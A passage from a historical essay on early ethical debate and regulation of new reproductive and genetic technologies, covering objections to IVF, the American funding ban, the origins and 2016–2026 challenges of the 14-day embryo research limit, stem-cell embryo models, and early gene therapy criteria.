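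Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, near Manchester, could collect ripe eggs through a small incision using a laparoscope, a thin viewing tube. Johnson's *A short history of IVF* describes how Steptoe, Edwards and the nurse-technician Jean Purdy began transferring embryos to women in December 1971. For years no transfer led to a birth, probably in part because the hormones used to make the ovaries release extra eggs also disturbed the lining of the womb. Late in 1977 the team stopped using the hormones and collected the single egg each woman produced naturally, which led to Louise Brown's birth.

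Many scientists doubted that in vitro fertilisation would work. *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, an obituary, describes a 1974 congress where Edwards showed photographs of his embryos. An eminent Cambridge professor said on leaving that the embryos were all dead.

### The objections of Kass and Ramsey

The American debate began in January 1971, according to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report to the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). That month, James Watson told a congressional panel that IVF, together with the cloning of frogs, could lead to attempts to clone people. The most developed criticism came from Leon Kass, in a medical journal in November 1971, and from Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, in 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering*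 (1972) reprinted Kass's paper for a House subcommittee, so some legislators could read it six years before the first IVF birth.

Kass's main objection to IVF was the risk to the child. Researchers had bred apparently normal mice by IVF, but in one experiment only 4 per cent of the eggs had become live young, and nobody had looked systematically for less obvious defects. Nobody had fertilised a monkey's egg outside the body. Testing an embryo might damage it, and even a large number of healthy monkeys could not rule out mental disability in children. An adult may accept a dangerous new treatment, and parents may accept one for a sick child, because the patient stands to benefit, but a child who does not yet exist has no illness to treat. Kass concluded that it was unethical to create a child and, in the same act, choose unknown hazards for it.

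One reply is that without IVF the child would not exist. Unless the child's life is so bad that it would be better never to have lived, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged the child. Philosophers later called this the non-identity problem. Kass compared IVF to inseminating a woman with sperm that a doctor had deliberately irradiated, which would surely wrong the child. But that doctor could have left the sperm alone, whereas the IVF child had no safer way of being conceived. Kass's argument is stronger if the duty is not to create children at high risk, whoever they turn out to be. He accepted the implication and wrote that couples in which both partners carry the same severe recessive disease should adopt.

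The standard he set is harder to defend. He required that IVF cause no more defects than ordinary conception, and he called for a moratorium on transferring embryos until researchers could assess and assure its safety. Yet he admitted that only human births could fully reveal the risk. Applied strictly, his rule would have prevented anyone from trying any new method of conception, however promising the animal results.

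Kass also denied that IVF was a medical treatment, because it satisfies a woman's wish for a child but leaves her as infertile as before, whereas surgery to repair her blocked tubes treats her. He did not object to the wish, but he thought that doctors who treated infertility as one person's disease would weaken the connection between having children and marriage. His reason for denying that IVF is a treatment would also exclude insulin and spectacles, which doctors prescribe even though they do not cure diabetes or short sight.

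Ramsey's last argument was that once doctors had introduced laboratory fertilisation for infertile wives, they could use it for any purpose. He called it "a giant step toward the full laboratory control of human reproduction". He thought that reproduction was morally right only through intercourse within marriage, and that a child should come from its parents' union and not be a product that technicians make and inspect. He would therefore have objected to IVF even if it were perfectly safe. People who do not share his theological view of marriage have little reason to accept his conclusion, but they can still share his worry that children would become products, since selecting embryos lets parents and doctors decide which possible child will be born.

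Kass also made the less-noticed point that the scientific reports contained almost nothing about what the women who supplied eggs had been told. He had reason to be suspicious. One of Steptoe's patients, Sylvia Allen, said in 1970 that she hoped to receive an embryo within weeks, although the procedure was far more likely to help future patients than her. Sanford Markham, a doctor at an American air force hospital near London who sent Edwards ovarian tissue in 1968, later told Johnson that his patients had agreed to its use in research but did not know what the research involved.

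### The replies of Edwards and Fletcher

Edwards welcomed the argument. In May 1971 he and an American lawyer, David Sharpe, published an essay in *Nature* on the social values at stake in human embryology. They described the benefits and risks of IVF, the legal questions, and the advantages and drawbacks of several kinds of regulation, and recommended that scientists consult people from other disciplines. Edwards thought that scientists might have to disclose facts that could hurt their own interests, and even lobby for laws. He responded to those who saw infertility as a convenient check on population growth by writing that "comments about overpopulation seem to be highly unjust to such an underprivileged minority".

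In 1974 Edwards published a long survey that answered Kass and Ramsey in detail. But his own plans partly supported their prediction. In 1965 he had proposed selecting embryos by sex, and in 1968 he and a student did it in rabbits. He denied that this was a reason to stop, because he regarded preventing inherited disease as one of the main benefits.

Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopalian theologian who taught medical ethics at the University of Virginia, gave the most general defence. He divided moralists into those who judge an act by its consequences and those who condemn whole classes of acts in advance, and he placed himself and most doctors in the first group. He held that laboratory reproduction would be right when it added to human well-being and wrong when it reduced it, and that each case had to be judged separately. He also warned against assuming that people should do something merely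 because they can. By 1974 he was arguing that such methods were in many ways better than ordinary conception.

Fletcher placed Kass among those who condemn acts in advance, which was only partly fair. Kass's argument from risk depends on consequences, and Fletcher had no better evidence about them than Kass did. If nobody knows the chance of harm, Fletcher's method cannot show that the first transfer is justified. The disagreement was therefore largely about what to do when the risk was unknown. Kass thought doctors should abstain when the person at risk could not consent, while Edwards was prepared to go ahead once he could find no sign of abnormality in the embryos.

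### The Medical Research Council's refusal

In February 1971 Edwards and Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), then Britain's main funder of medical research, for long-term support. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* records that their proposal aimed to relieve infertility and eventually to prevent the birth of children with certain inherited disorders. The MRC refused about two months later.

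*Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), by Johnson, Sarah Franklin and two colleagues, reconstructs the decision from archives. The MRC was not hostile at first and invited the pair to join its new clinical research centre at Northwick Park, on the edge of London. They preferred to seek a grant to work at Cambridge, where the clinical facilities were poor, and so had to compete with every other applicant.

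The referees gave several reasons for refusing. Most of them thought, in line with government policy, that limiting fertility mattered more than treating infertility. They saw IVF as an experiment on human beings rather than a treatment, so they demanded a high level of safety. They feared severe abnormalities and wanted studies in primates first. They also disliked the publicity. One referee complained that Edwards used radio, television and the press to change public attitudes, and thought the public too ill-informed to evaluate the work.

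Two of these reasons closely resemble Kass's, but the MRC refused the grant seven months before his paper appeared. Doctors and scientists had independently made the same demand for primate studies, probably because such studies were the ordinary precaution in medical research. Ethical concerns therefore affected funding before the first birth, but the published objections of Kass and Ramsey cannot have caused the refusal.

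Without MRC funding, Edwards and Purdy spent the next seven years making twelve-hour round trips between Cambridge and a small hospital near Oldham. The Independent reports that a large private donation from America kept the work going, and that without it Louise Brown might never have been born. MRC money would have made the work easier and might have brought the birth forward. But the team would still have had to solve the problem of implantation, and nobody can say how much sooner they would have done so.

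The MRC quickly reversed its policy in 1978–79, after two healthy births, and became a strong supporter of research on IVF and embryos. Johnson argues in *Why the MRC didn't fund research* (Medical Xpress, 2010) that this history disproves the idea that ethics can only react to science, because Edwards had stimulated so much debate beforehand. Yet he also found that British medical and scientific leaders, with few exceptions, would not engage seriously with the ethical questions until 1978. Both observations seem right, since the debate took place early but most of those with power joined it only after a baby had been born, when the MRC already had a policy to reverse.

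### The American rule of 1975

HEW began drafting rules on IVF in 1973. Its draft that November would have barred federal support for transferring embryos to women until animal studies, including studies in primates, had satisfied reviewers that the technique was safe. The draft also called for guidelines on the responsibilities of parents and researchers to be in place before anyone attempted a transfer, and required an ethics board to review all proposals for human IVF research.

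The department removed most of this detail over the next two years. The final rule, of August 1975, required only that before HEW funded any proposal involving human IVF, an ethics board review it and advise on whether it was ethically acceptable. HEW did not create that board, the Ethics Advisory Board, until September 1977, so for two years the rule worked as a moratorium on federally funded IVF research, although no official had decided to ban it.

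Drafts of the rule gave much more space to research on fetuses, pregnant women and children than to IVF, and officials did not expect a successful embryo transfer soon. Ethicists had also lost interest. The Ethics Advisory Board found little new ethical writing on IVF from 1975 until mid-1978, when the birth revived the debate.

### The Ethics Advisory Board's advice and its lapse

The board had one application, from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. After Louise Brown's birth, HEW's secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to examine the ethics of IVF in general. It held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 pieces of correspondence. Several people from the earlier debate took part. Kass wrote a paper for the board, Ramsey sent written testimony, and LeRoy Walters of the Kennedy Institute surveyed the ethical literature. Richard McCormick, a Jesuit theologian who had condemned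 laboratory reproduction, was a member.

In May 1979 the board concluded that research on human IVF was ethically acceptable, by which it meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted". It thought an embryo deserved profound respect but did not necessarily have the rights of a person. Researchers would need informed consent from everyone who gave eggs or sperm, could keep embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days, and could transfer them only within married couples. They would also have to warn the public if evidence emerged of a higher risk of abnormal children.

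The board's members still knew very little about the safety of IVF. Edwards and Steptoe had reported four pregnancies from 32 transfers, and two of the pregnancies had ended in miscarriage. A few animal studies had found abnormal offspring, but nobody knew the cause. The board recommended more research in animals, especially primates, and asked HEW to collect results from clinics around the world. It expected private clinics to offer IVF whatever the government did, and thought federal involvement could help measure the risks and prevent abuses. It declined to say how much money, if any, HEW should spend.

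Christianity Today reported that federal funding might follow, but none did. HEW did not approve the Vanderbilt application, and Pierre Soupart, the scientist behind it, died in 1981 without receiving the money. The board's charter expired in September 1980 and the government did not renew it. The 1975 rule still required every proposal to have advice from the board, which no longer existed. Successive administrations could therefore prevent federal research on IVF by not appointing anyone.

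Congress removed the requirement in 1993. The following year an NIH expert panel recommended funding some embryo research, including, in limited cases, research on embryos created for the purpose. In December 1994 President Bill Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research. Before the NIH had funded any of the other research the panel had recommended, Congress added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to a spending bill, which became law in January 1996. The amendment forbids federal health agencies to pay for creating embryos for research, or for research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more than a low level of risk. Congress has renewed it every year since. It does not restrict private research or treatment.

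American clinics opened despite the ban on federal funding, and the first American IVF baby was born in December 1981 after treatment at a clinic in Norfolk, Virginia. IVF now accounts for more than 2 per cent of births in the country. Knowles (2000), in *Science Policy and the Law*, argues that withholding federal money had tremendous consequences for the privatisation of embryo research and the ownership of what it produced. But clinics also had commercial reasons to grow, and because American medicine is mostly private, they would probably have formed a large private industry even if the NIH had paid for research. The ban probably affected what researchers learned about IVF more than how many people used it.

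### How the predictions turned out

By 2010 some 4.3 million children had been born through IVF and related treatments, and the total has since passed ten million. Most are healthy, but birth defects are somewhat more common among them than among other children. *Reproductive Technologies and the Risk of Birth Defects* (Davies and colleagues, 2012) examined about 300,000 births in South Australia and found defects in 8.3 per cent of children conceived with assisted reproduction and 5.8 per cent of other children. After allowing for differences such as the mother's age, it found no clear increase with standard IVF, but an increase remained when doctors had injected a single sperm into the egg. *Congenital heart defects in children born after assisted reproductive technology* (Sargisian and colleagues, 2024) used records of 7.7 million Nordic births and found major heart defects in 1.84 per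 cent of children born after assisted reproduction and 1.15 per cent of the rest. Some of the excess probably comes from the parents' infertility and not from the laboratory procedures, but the two effects are difficult to separate.

Kass was therefore right that there might be a risk and that early results in mice could not rule it out. IVF may still fail his test of causing no more defects than ordinary conception, yet very few people now think doctors should stop offering it. He was mistaken mainly about how much extra risk parents may reasonably accept.

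The largest medical harm came from multiple births, which Kass and Ramsey hardly discussed. Doctors often transferred several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy, and twins and triplets are much more likely to be born early and underweight. Around 2000, more than half of American babies conceived by assisted reproduction were twins, triplets or more. In 1965, Edwards had recommended transferring a single embryo. His advice was right and came several years before IVF was feasible, but clinics largely ignored it for decades because patients were paying for a pregnancy and each attempt was expensive.

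Predictions about the family are harder to judge. IVF led to egg donation, gestational surrogacy and embryo selection, much as Kass expected, but whether these are harms depends on one's view of the family. The psychologist Susan Golombok, who followed such families in Britain and elsewhere over many years, generally found the children as well adjusted as others, which is evidence against the fear that they would suffer psychologically. Her findings do not refute Ramsey's objection, which did not depend on how the children turned out.

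Americans accepted IVF quickly, though with reservations. In a Gallup poll after Louise Brown's birth, 60 per cent favoured it. A Harris survey of 1,501 women in August 1978 found that 85 per cent thought it should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children. But 63 per cent wanted it banned as standard practice until research had shown whether it caused birth defects, and half opposed federal funding of that research. Many therefore seem to have wanted the research done without federal money. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 70 per cent of Americans thought access to IVF was a good thing and 8 per cent thought it was bad.

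Kass changed his mind only in part. After the birth, Kass (1979) recalled having concluded in 1972 that it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers. By 1979 he no longer thought it wrong in itself for a married couple to use IVF with their own egg and sperm, but he still worried about embryo research and about how IVF might later be used. In *A Conversation with Dr. Leon Kass* (1979) he asked what part the federal government should play in morally questionable research. From 2001 to 2005 he chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, which in 2004 recommended studying the health of IVF children and monitoring clinics better, but did not propose banning IVF.

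### Ethicists and abortion politics

There is some evidence that the early objections influenced American policy. Kass and Ramsey published in leading journals, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called for a moratorium on human IVF research when it announced Ramsey's essay. In its 1973 draft, HEW asked for primate studies and for rules on researchers' responsibilities, both of which Kass had proposed. But no source shows that HEW took these ideas from him, and the MRC's referees had thought of primate studies independently. The link is better documented in 1979, when Kass and Ramsey put their objections to the board directly, but the board still approved the research.

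The rival explanation is that abortion politics mainly determined what happened. In January 1973 the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, and opponents of abortion began campaigning against research on fetuses. HEW drafted its rule during that dispute. Anti-abortion groups spoke at many of the board's hearings, and some witnesses objected to any research that intentionally allowed embryos to die. The administrations of Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, which opposed abortion, left the board vacant for twelve years.

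The best evidence for this explanation is what the Dickey-Wicker amendment covers. It protects embryos from destruction and injury in research. Kass's 1971 paper was about the safety of the children who would be born, and he explicitly distinguished that question from whether a fetus has a right to life. If his arguments had produced the amendment, it would probably have set conditions on animal testing or on transferring embryos to women. But Congress left clinics free to transfer embryos and stopped federal scientists from studying them.

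Britain also had an organised anti-abortion movement. Two groups, LIFE and the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, opposed IVF and embryo research, with considerable support in the Conservative Party (Franklin 2019, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*). Yet Parliament passed a permissive law in 1990, following the Warnock Committee's proposals. Abortion politics alone therefore does not explain the American result. The two countries differed in the strength of their anti-abortion movements, but also in their institutions. Britain appointed a committee whose proposals the government eventually put to Parliament, whereas the United States had a rule that blocked funding whenever a required board was missing.

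Most likely, abortion politics kept the American ban in place and the 1975 rule made this easy. Opponents of embryo research did not need to win a vote during the 1980s, because funding could not resume until the government appointed a new board. The early ethical debate probably helped put IVF into the rule, though the dispute over fetal research might have done so on its own. Without the rule, the NIH might have funded some IVF research around 1980, and Congress would have had to stop it openly, as it did in 1996.

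People who believe embryos have full moral status may consider the ban a benefit, since it kept public money out of research they think is wrong. But it served Kass's original aims poorly. He had asked for careful safety studies and questioned whether a team of doctors should decide on its own to go ahead. Without federal funding, American clinics made most of those decisions privately, and the government lost its best means of learning the risks.

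## The 14-day limit on embryo research, 1979 to 2026

The 14-day limit is the clearest case in this history of a rule written decades before anyone could break it. In 1979, the Ethics Advisory Board advised that researchers should keep human embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. Nobody could then keep one alive for much more than a week. The American government never funded the research that the board had approved, but the British Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it too. Researchers first came close to the limit in 2016, 37 years after the board's report.

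### What happens around day 14

A fertilised egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight, and by about the fifth day it has become a hollow ball called a blastocyst. Most of its cells go on to form the placenta and the membranes around the fetus, and only a small cluster inside forms the fetus. In the womb, the blastocyst starts to attach to the lining towards the end of the first week and is fully embedded by about the end of the second. Meanwhile, the inner cluster flattens into a disc.

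At about day 14, a thickened line called the primitive streak appears at one end of the embryonic disc. Cells moving through it form the three layers that give rise to all the organs. Until then, the disc can split and produce identical twins, or it may form no streak, in which case no fetus develops. Once a single streak has formed, the embryo can normally become only one individual.

Twinning does not quite show that before day 14 there is no particular person whom research could wrong, though some people draw that conclusion. A flatworm cut in half becomes two flatworms, yet it was one flatworm beforehand. Someone who thinks an embryo matters morally from fertilisation can therefore accept the facts about twinning and still reject the limit. People who think that only a being with feelings can be wronged will find 14 days needlessly strict, since the first nerve tissue appears at around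 day 17 and a fetus cannot feel pain until many weeks later.

The 14-day limit had no practical effect on laboratories at first. Greely (2022) notes in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that for most of the rule's history, nobody knew how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days.

### How the Warnock Committee chose the number

The Warnock Committee had to decide whether Britain should allow research on embryos at all. Franklin reconstructs its reasoning from official files that came to light in 2016 and from interviews with participants. By November 1983, the committee had received eight letters from the public supporting IVF, 123 opposing IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objecting to experiments on embryos. People who write to committees are not a fair sample of the public, but the members could see that they would need to offer some firm limit. Warnock privately told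 officials that she had no objection to experiments at any stage.

A briefing paper that autumn asked whether research should stop at five or six days, when implantation begins, at 11 or 12, when it ends, or at 14. The Home Office's chief inspector had suggested 20 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists 17. The paper warned that supporters of research usually based their limits on how long embryos could survive in the laboratory, and that a technical breakthrough could overturn any such limit. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later explained that if the reason for 14 days was that embryos did not last any longer, the committee would have no defence "when some clever person manages to keep them going for twenty-one".

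The officials had therefore foreseen the problem that arose in 2016, and the committee looked for a reason for a limit that better equipment would not undermine. It relied on one of its members, the biologist Anne McLaren, who explained the stages of development and separated the early embryo, most of which becomes placenta and membranes, from what the committee called "the embryo proper". In BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, Warnock recalls learning from McLaren that the primitive streak becomes the beginnings of the spinal cord. According to Croft, most members were persuaded by the argument that until the streak appears nobody can tell whether there will be one individual, two or none.

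In December 1983 the committee settled on 14 days. Its draft wording, "not beyond the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation", closely resembles that of the American board, which had also linked 14 days to the end of implantation. The committee may well have taken the number from the American report, directly or through other scientists, but Franklin's account does not document this. The minutes record only that some members thought scientists widely regarded 14 days as reasonable.

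### Why the committee wanted a limit people could count

The primitive streak alone would not have made a good legal limit. Warnock said in 2008 that another scientist might have proposed a more important stage of development, or claimed that a particular embryo was developing late. The committee needed a limit for which "you could count the days on the calendar", because anyone who went past it would be committing a crime. An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records without examining the embryo. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock as saying that "everyone can count up to 14", though she denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily.

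Biology narrowed the choice of limit but did not determine it. The committee also considered pain, observing in its report that nerve tissue begins to develop at around day 17 and that subtracting a few days would leave no possibility of the embryo feeling anything. The same reasoning would have supported a limit of 12 or 16 days. Croft considered the justification "tortuous" because there is no point at which the embryo suddenly becomes special. The number was a compromise between people who wanted no research and people who wanted as much as possible, and the biology gave both the committee and Parliament a respectable reason to accept it.

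Even so, seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Some opposed it altogether, and others opposed creating embryos for research. The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human* quotes the majority's conclusion that research should continue under "stringent controls". A new licensing authority would approve each project, and unauthorised use of an embryo would be a criminal offence.

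### From the report to the Act of 1990

The government published the report on 18 July 1984. In a House of Lords debate that October, recorded in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation*, the Marquess of Reading complained that the report denied the embryo the status of a human person without saying what a human person was. The committee had deliberately avoided this question. Its members had agreed early on that when life begins is a matter of belief as much as of science, and had asked instead how much protection an embryo should have.

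Parliament at first seemed likely to ban the research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to ban it, introduced by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Scientists and patients then began to campaign for research, and the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the 14-day limit. Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research.

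The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 combines the limit counted in days with the biological one. Nobody may keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days from the day the egg and sperm are mixed. Time in a freezer does not count towards the 14 days. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the licensing body that the committee had wanted.

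The reversal between 1985 and 1990 had several causes, including the campaign and the prospect of testing embryos for inherited disease, so the limit does not fully explain it. But the limit gave hesitant members of parliament an option between banning embryo research and leaving it unrestricted. Its largest effect before 2016 was probably that it helped make research on the first week of development legal.

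### Adoption in other countries

In 1984, a committee in the Australian state of Victoria also recommended a 14-day limit. Franklin counts more than a dozen countries that now apply the limit, including India and China. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, included it in guidelines that many universities and journals follow. Germany instead prohibited all destructive research on embryos in 1990.

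The limit probably spread because a government that wanted to permit some research could adopt a number that another country had already defended. Researchers would not object, since none could grow embryos for that long. It is hard to say what other countries would have chosen without the British example, but a limit around implantation or the primitive streak seems likely, since British medical bodies and officials had independently suggested several in that range.

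### The 2016 culture experiments

In May 2016 two teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York reported that they had kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Researchers had assumed that an embryo needed contact with the mother's tissue to develop past the first week. The teams let the embryos attach to the bottom of a dish, using a method that had worked with mice. The embryos organised themselves into the expected types of cell without any tissue from a womb. Both teams ended the experiments because of the 14-day rule.

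This is the strongest documented link so far between early work and laboratory practice. It runs from the committee's minutes of December 1983, through the report and the Act, to scientists destroying embryos on a particular day. In Cambridge, continuing would have been a crime. No law required the New York team to stop, because Congress had restricted only federal funding and the work was privately funded. The team stopped because it followed professional guidelines, whose limit had begun in government reports.

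It is less clear how much the teams gave up. The embryos had flattened against the dish and no longer had the shape of embryos in a womb, so they might not have developed much further. But in 2019 two Chinese groups kept monkey embryos alive for up to 20 days, which suggested that human embryos could also survive longer. In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, states that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because of any technical obstacle.

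The limit may also affect research that complies with it. PET, a British charity that campaigns on fertility and genetics, argues that the limit discourages scientists from proposing projects that approach 14 days and makes permission and funding for them harder to get. PET favours an extension and gives no count of abandoned projects. Still, a funder might reasonably hesitate to pay for an experiment that has to stop just as it becomes informative.

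### Proposals to extend the limit

Commentators began calling for a review as soon as the 2016 results appeared. At a conference at Harvard, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun said people should treat the rule as a "public-policy tool" and not as a strict line between right and wrong, BioEdge reports. In 2021 the ISSCR removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities without setting a new limit. It asked national bodies to lead public discussion, and said that where the public and the law supported longer culture, a specialised committee could consider individual projects. The change did not affect national laws, but scientists in countries without a law no longer faced the clear professional prohibition that had stopped the New York team.

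Most later proposals suggested 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended this in 2023, and *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, explains that supporters hoped to study the "black box" of development between days 14 and 28, when many miscarriages and birth defects may originate. Researchers can sometimes study older embryos from abortions and miscarriages, but very early ones are hard to obtain. Greely proposes basing the limit on this gap, which he puts at the first four or five weeks. Because his argument rests on what researchers need, it will not persuade anyone who thinks the embryo's status settles the matter.

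In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the British limit, also to 28 days. HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson acknowledged that some people reject all embryo research, and that others accept the present law but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for longer. The second objection is harder for supporters of extension to answer, because researchers had been able to study the second week for only eight years. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, had already criticised the HFEA's wider plans for reform in *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, warning that "future-proofing" the Act could remove the time limit entirely.

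The latest proposal, and the one with the longest limit, comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which concluded its own review on 8 December 2026. It recommends a maximum of 30 days, long enough to study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone wanting to go past 14 days would have to justify a particular limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence. Warnock's committee had chosen a limit that fell safely before the nervous system began to form, and studying that formation is now one of the main reasons for changing it.

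The Council drew on a public dialogue in which 129 people took part in community discussions and about 100 attended a citizens' summit. Sciencewise's project page, *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), reports that most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where it should be. The organisers did not ask them to vote on the options, so the dialogue is stronger evidence of support for a fixed limit than for a limit of 30 days. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes an earlier dialogue in which most of the 70 participants favoured extending or modifying the limit in some way.

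As of December 2026, British law still prohibits research on an embryo after 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that comes first. Only Parliament can amend the Act, so neither the HFEA nor the Nuffield Council can change the limit. France is preparing to update its bioethics law, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considers what that might mean for embryo research there.

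### Embryo models made from stem cells

Warnock's officials looked far ahead in some respects. A 1983 briefing paper mentioned stem cells, replacement organs, cloning, human–animal hybrids and growing a fetus outside the womb. It did not mention embryo models, structures that researchers make from stem cells to imitate an embryo. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and in 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used stem cells to build a model with many of the features of a 14-day embryo.

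The 14-day rule was easy to enforce because it relied on counting days, but counting days does not work for these models. They are not made by fertilisation, so there is no first day to count from. A model can also skip stages and resemble a two-week embryo after only several days in the laboratory. The primitive streak is not a dependable substitute, because a researcher could build a model that forms a streak but lacks the tissues it would need to develop further, or one that grows other organs without ever forming a streak.

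British scientists and ethicists published a voluntary code for research on stem-cell-based embryo models in 2024. It sets no single time limit and provides for a committee to review each project. In PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, the Nuffield Council calls for legislation that treats the models separately from embryos, bans their transfer into a human or animal womb, and prevents the creation of models able to feel pain. The ISSCR's 2025 guidelines similarly prohibit transfer to a womb and growing a model to the point where it could survive. Nobody has shown that a human model could develop into a baby, so these last prohibitions were also written before the technology was known to be feasible. The moral status of the models is still debated. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, reports a new ethical framework from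 the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues.

### Did the limit hold because it was early, or because it was free?

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, gives the less flattering explanation in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. The limit hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it, and scientists began asking for more time once they could use it. She wonders whether it was ever a moral constraint, or just a symbol of what the public would accept. She points out that the public hears about the benefits of research beyond 14 days from the scientists who stand to gain from it, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated.

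The timing supports her. For 37 years nobody had to give up an experiment to comply, so compliance in that period is almost no evidence of the rule's strength. The rule has only been tested since 2016. Laboratories have continued to observe it, including some that faced no criminal penalty, but expert support for it weakened within five years. Obeying it has also required little sacrifice so far, because few teams can culture embryos well enough to need more time. If the limit survives after methods improve, that will be much better evidence of its strength.

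However, the limit blocked no research that scientists could yet do in 1984, which is also a reason to think that acting early helped. No laboratory had a research programme to protect and no company had invested in third-week embryos, so the committee could bargain over the number of days without any powerful group standing to lose. Collingridge's control horn predicts this advantage. Once the limit was in a statute, those who wanted to change it had to persuade Parliament, and ten years after the Cambridge experiment they had not yet done so. A committee first considering a limit in 2016 would have faced scientists who already had results and specific plans for day 15. It might still have chosen a limit, but probably a later one.

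The rule's clarity seems to have mattered at least as much as its timing. A vague early rule, such as a duty to stop when the embryo becomes an individual, would have left the teams of 2016 room to dispute when they had to stop. Even the proposals to replace the 14-day limit keep much of the committee's design, with a number of days set in statute and a regulator to license each project. Early work may therefore have had a more lasting influence on the form of the law than on the number of days it allows.

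This case supports ethical work on distant technologies less than its long lead time suggests. The American board took up embryo research because it had a funding application to review, and the British government set up the Warnock Committee in response to Louise Brown's birth. Both had to advise on IVF and on the embryos that laboratories could already make. Nobody convened a committee to discuss embryos in their third week. The limit on future research was a by-product of regulating IVF, which already existed, so the people who drew it up had an audience, a budget and a bill to put it in, all of which Kass and Ramsey lacked when they wrote before the first birth.

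Whether the limit did good depends largely on the moral status one gives an embryo. For people who believe it has a right to life from fertilisation, the rule mainly made destroying it respectable. Those who think only sentience matters may believe the rule delayed research on miscarriage and birth defects by a decade, though nobody knows how much that research would have found. The rule looks best to people between these positions, who think an embryo deserves some respect, and more as it develops. The committee had been trying to write roughly this view into law.

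## Human gene therapy, 1967 to 1999

Gene therapy means treating a disease by putting new genetic material into a patient's cells. American officials wrote rules for reviewing it several years before they approved the first trial. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which had adopted the Asilomar rules in 1975, agreed on its questions for applicants in 1985, and doctors gave the first authorised treatment in September 1990. Gene therapy is a better test of whether early work can help than the 14-day limit, because officials wrote these rules with the new technology itself in mind, while the 14-day limit was a by-product of regulating IVF.

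### Nirenberg's question and the criteria of 1972

Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist at the NIH, had helped work out how cells read the genetic code. In a one-page editorial in *Science*, *Will Society Be Prepared?* (1967), he warned that people might learn to program their own cells before they could assess the consequences. He expected scientists to program cells with synthetic genetic messages within 25 years, and wanted them not to do this in people until an informed society was wise enough to decide. The first authorised treatment came 23 years after the editorial, close to his estimate.

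The geneticist Joshua Lederberg shared some of this concern, but he replied in *Dangers of Reprogramming Cells* (1967) that Nirenberg's language might mislead the public and undercut the research needed to gain that wisdom. That August, he also told fellow geneticists to distinguish changes to body cells from changes to reproductive cells. A repair to his own body cells would die with him, and he saw no more reason to forbid it than to forbid hormones. He thought changes that a patient's children would inherit required a much clearer idea of what doctors were doing. Officials made essentially the same distinction in the 1980s.

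Neither man proposed rules. The first detailed criteria came from the physician Theodore Friedmann and from Richard Roblin, who later helped to draft the moratorium letter on recombinant DNA. They were responding to an actual attempt. Around 1970, doctors had infected sisters in Germany with a rabbit virus, hoping that it would supply the gene for an enzyme the girls lacked. It did not work. In *Gene therapy for human genetic disease?* (1972), Friedmann and Roblin pointed out that the virus might not even carry the gene. It might only prompt infected cells to make their own enzyme, which the girls could not do. They supported further research but opposed any more attempts in patients for the foreseeable future, and set out what researchers should do first:

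- Establish exactly what is wrong with the patient's protein, because a new gene will not help with every kind of defect.
- Study enough untreated cases to know how the disease develops and how well other treatments work.
- Use DNA of known quality, under standards that a body such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would enforce.
- Test the method in animals, and look for cancer and for genetic damage in their offspring.
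- Where possible, correct the defect in the patient's own skin cells in the laboratory.

They also foresaw trouble with consent, since many patients would be newborns whose parents would have to decide without knowing the risks. They thought hospital committees, colleagues and funding bodies would probably be enough to protect patients from doctors overeager to try a new procedure, as long as attempts were rare.

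### Martin Cline's unapproved treatments

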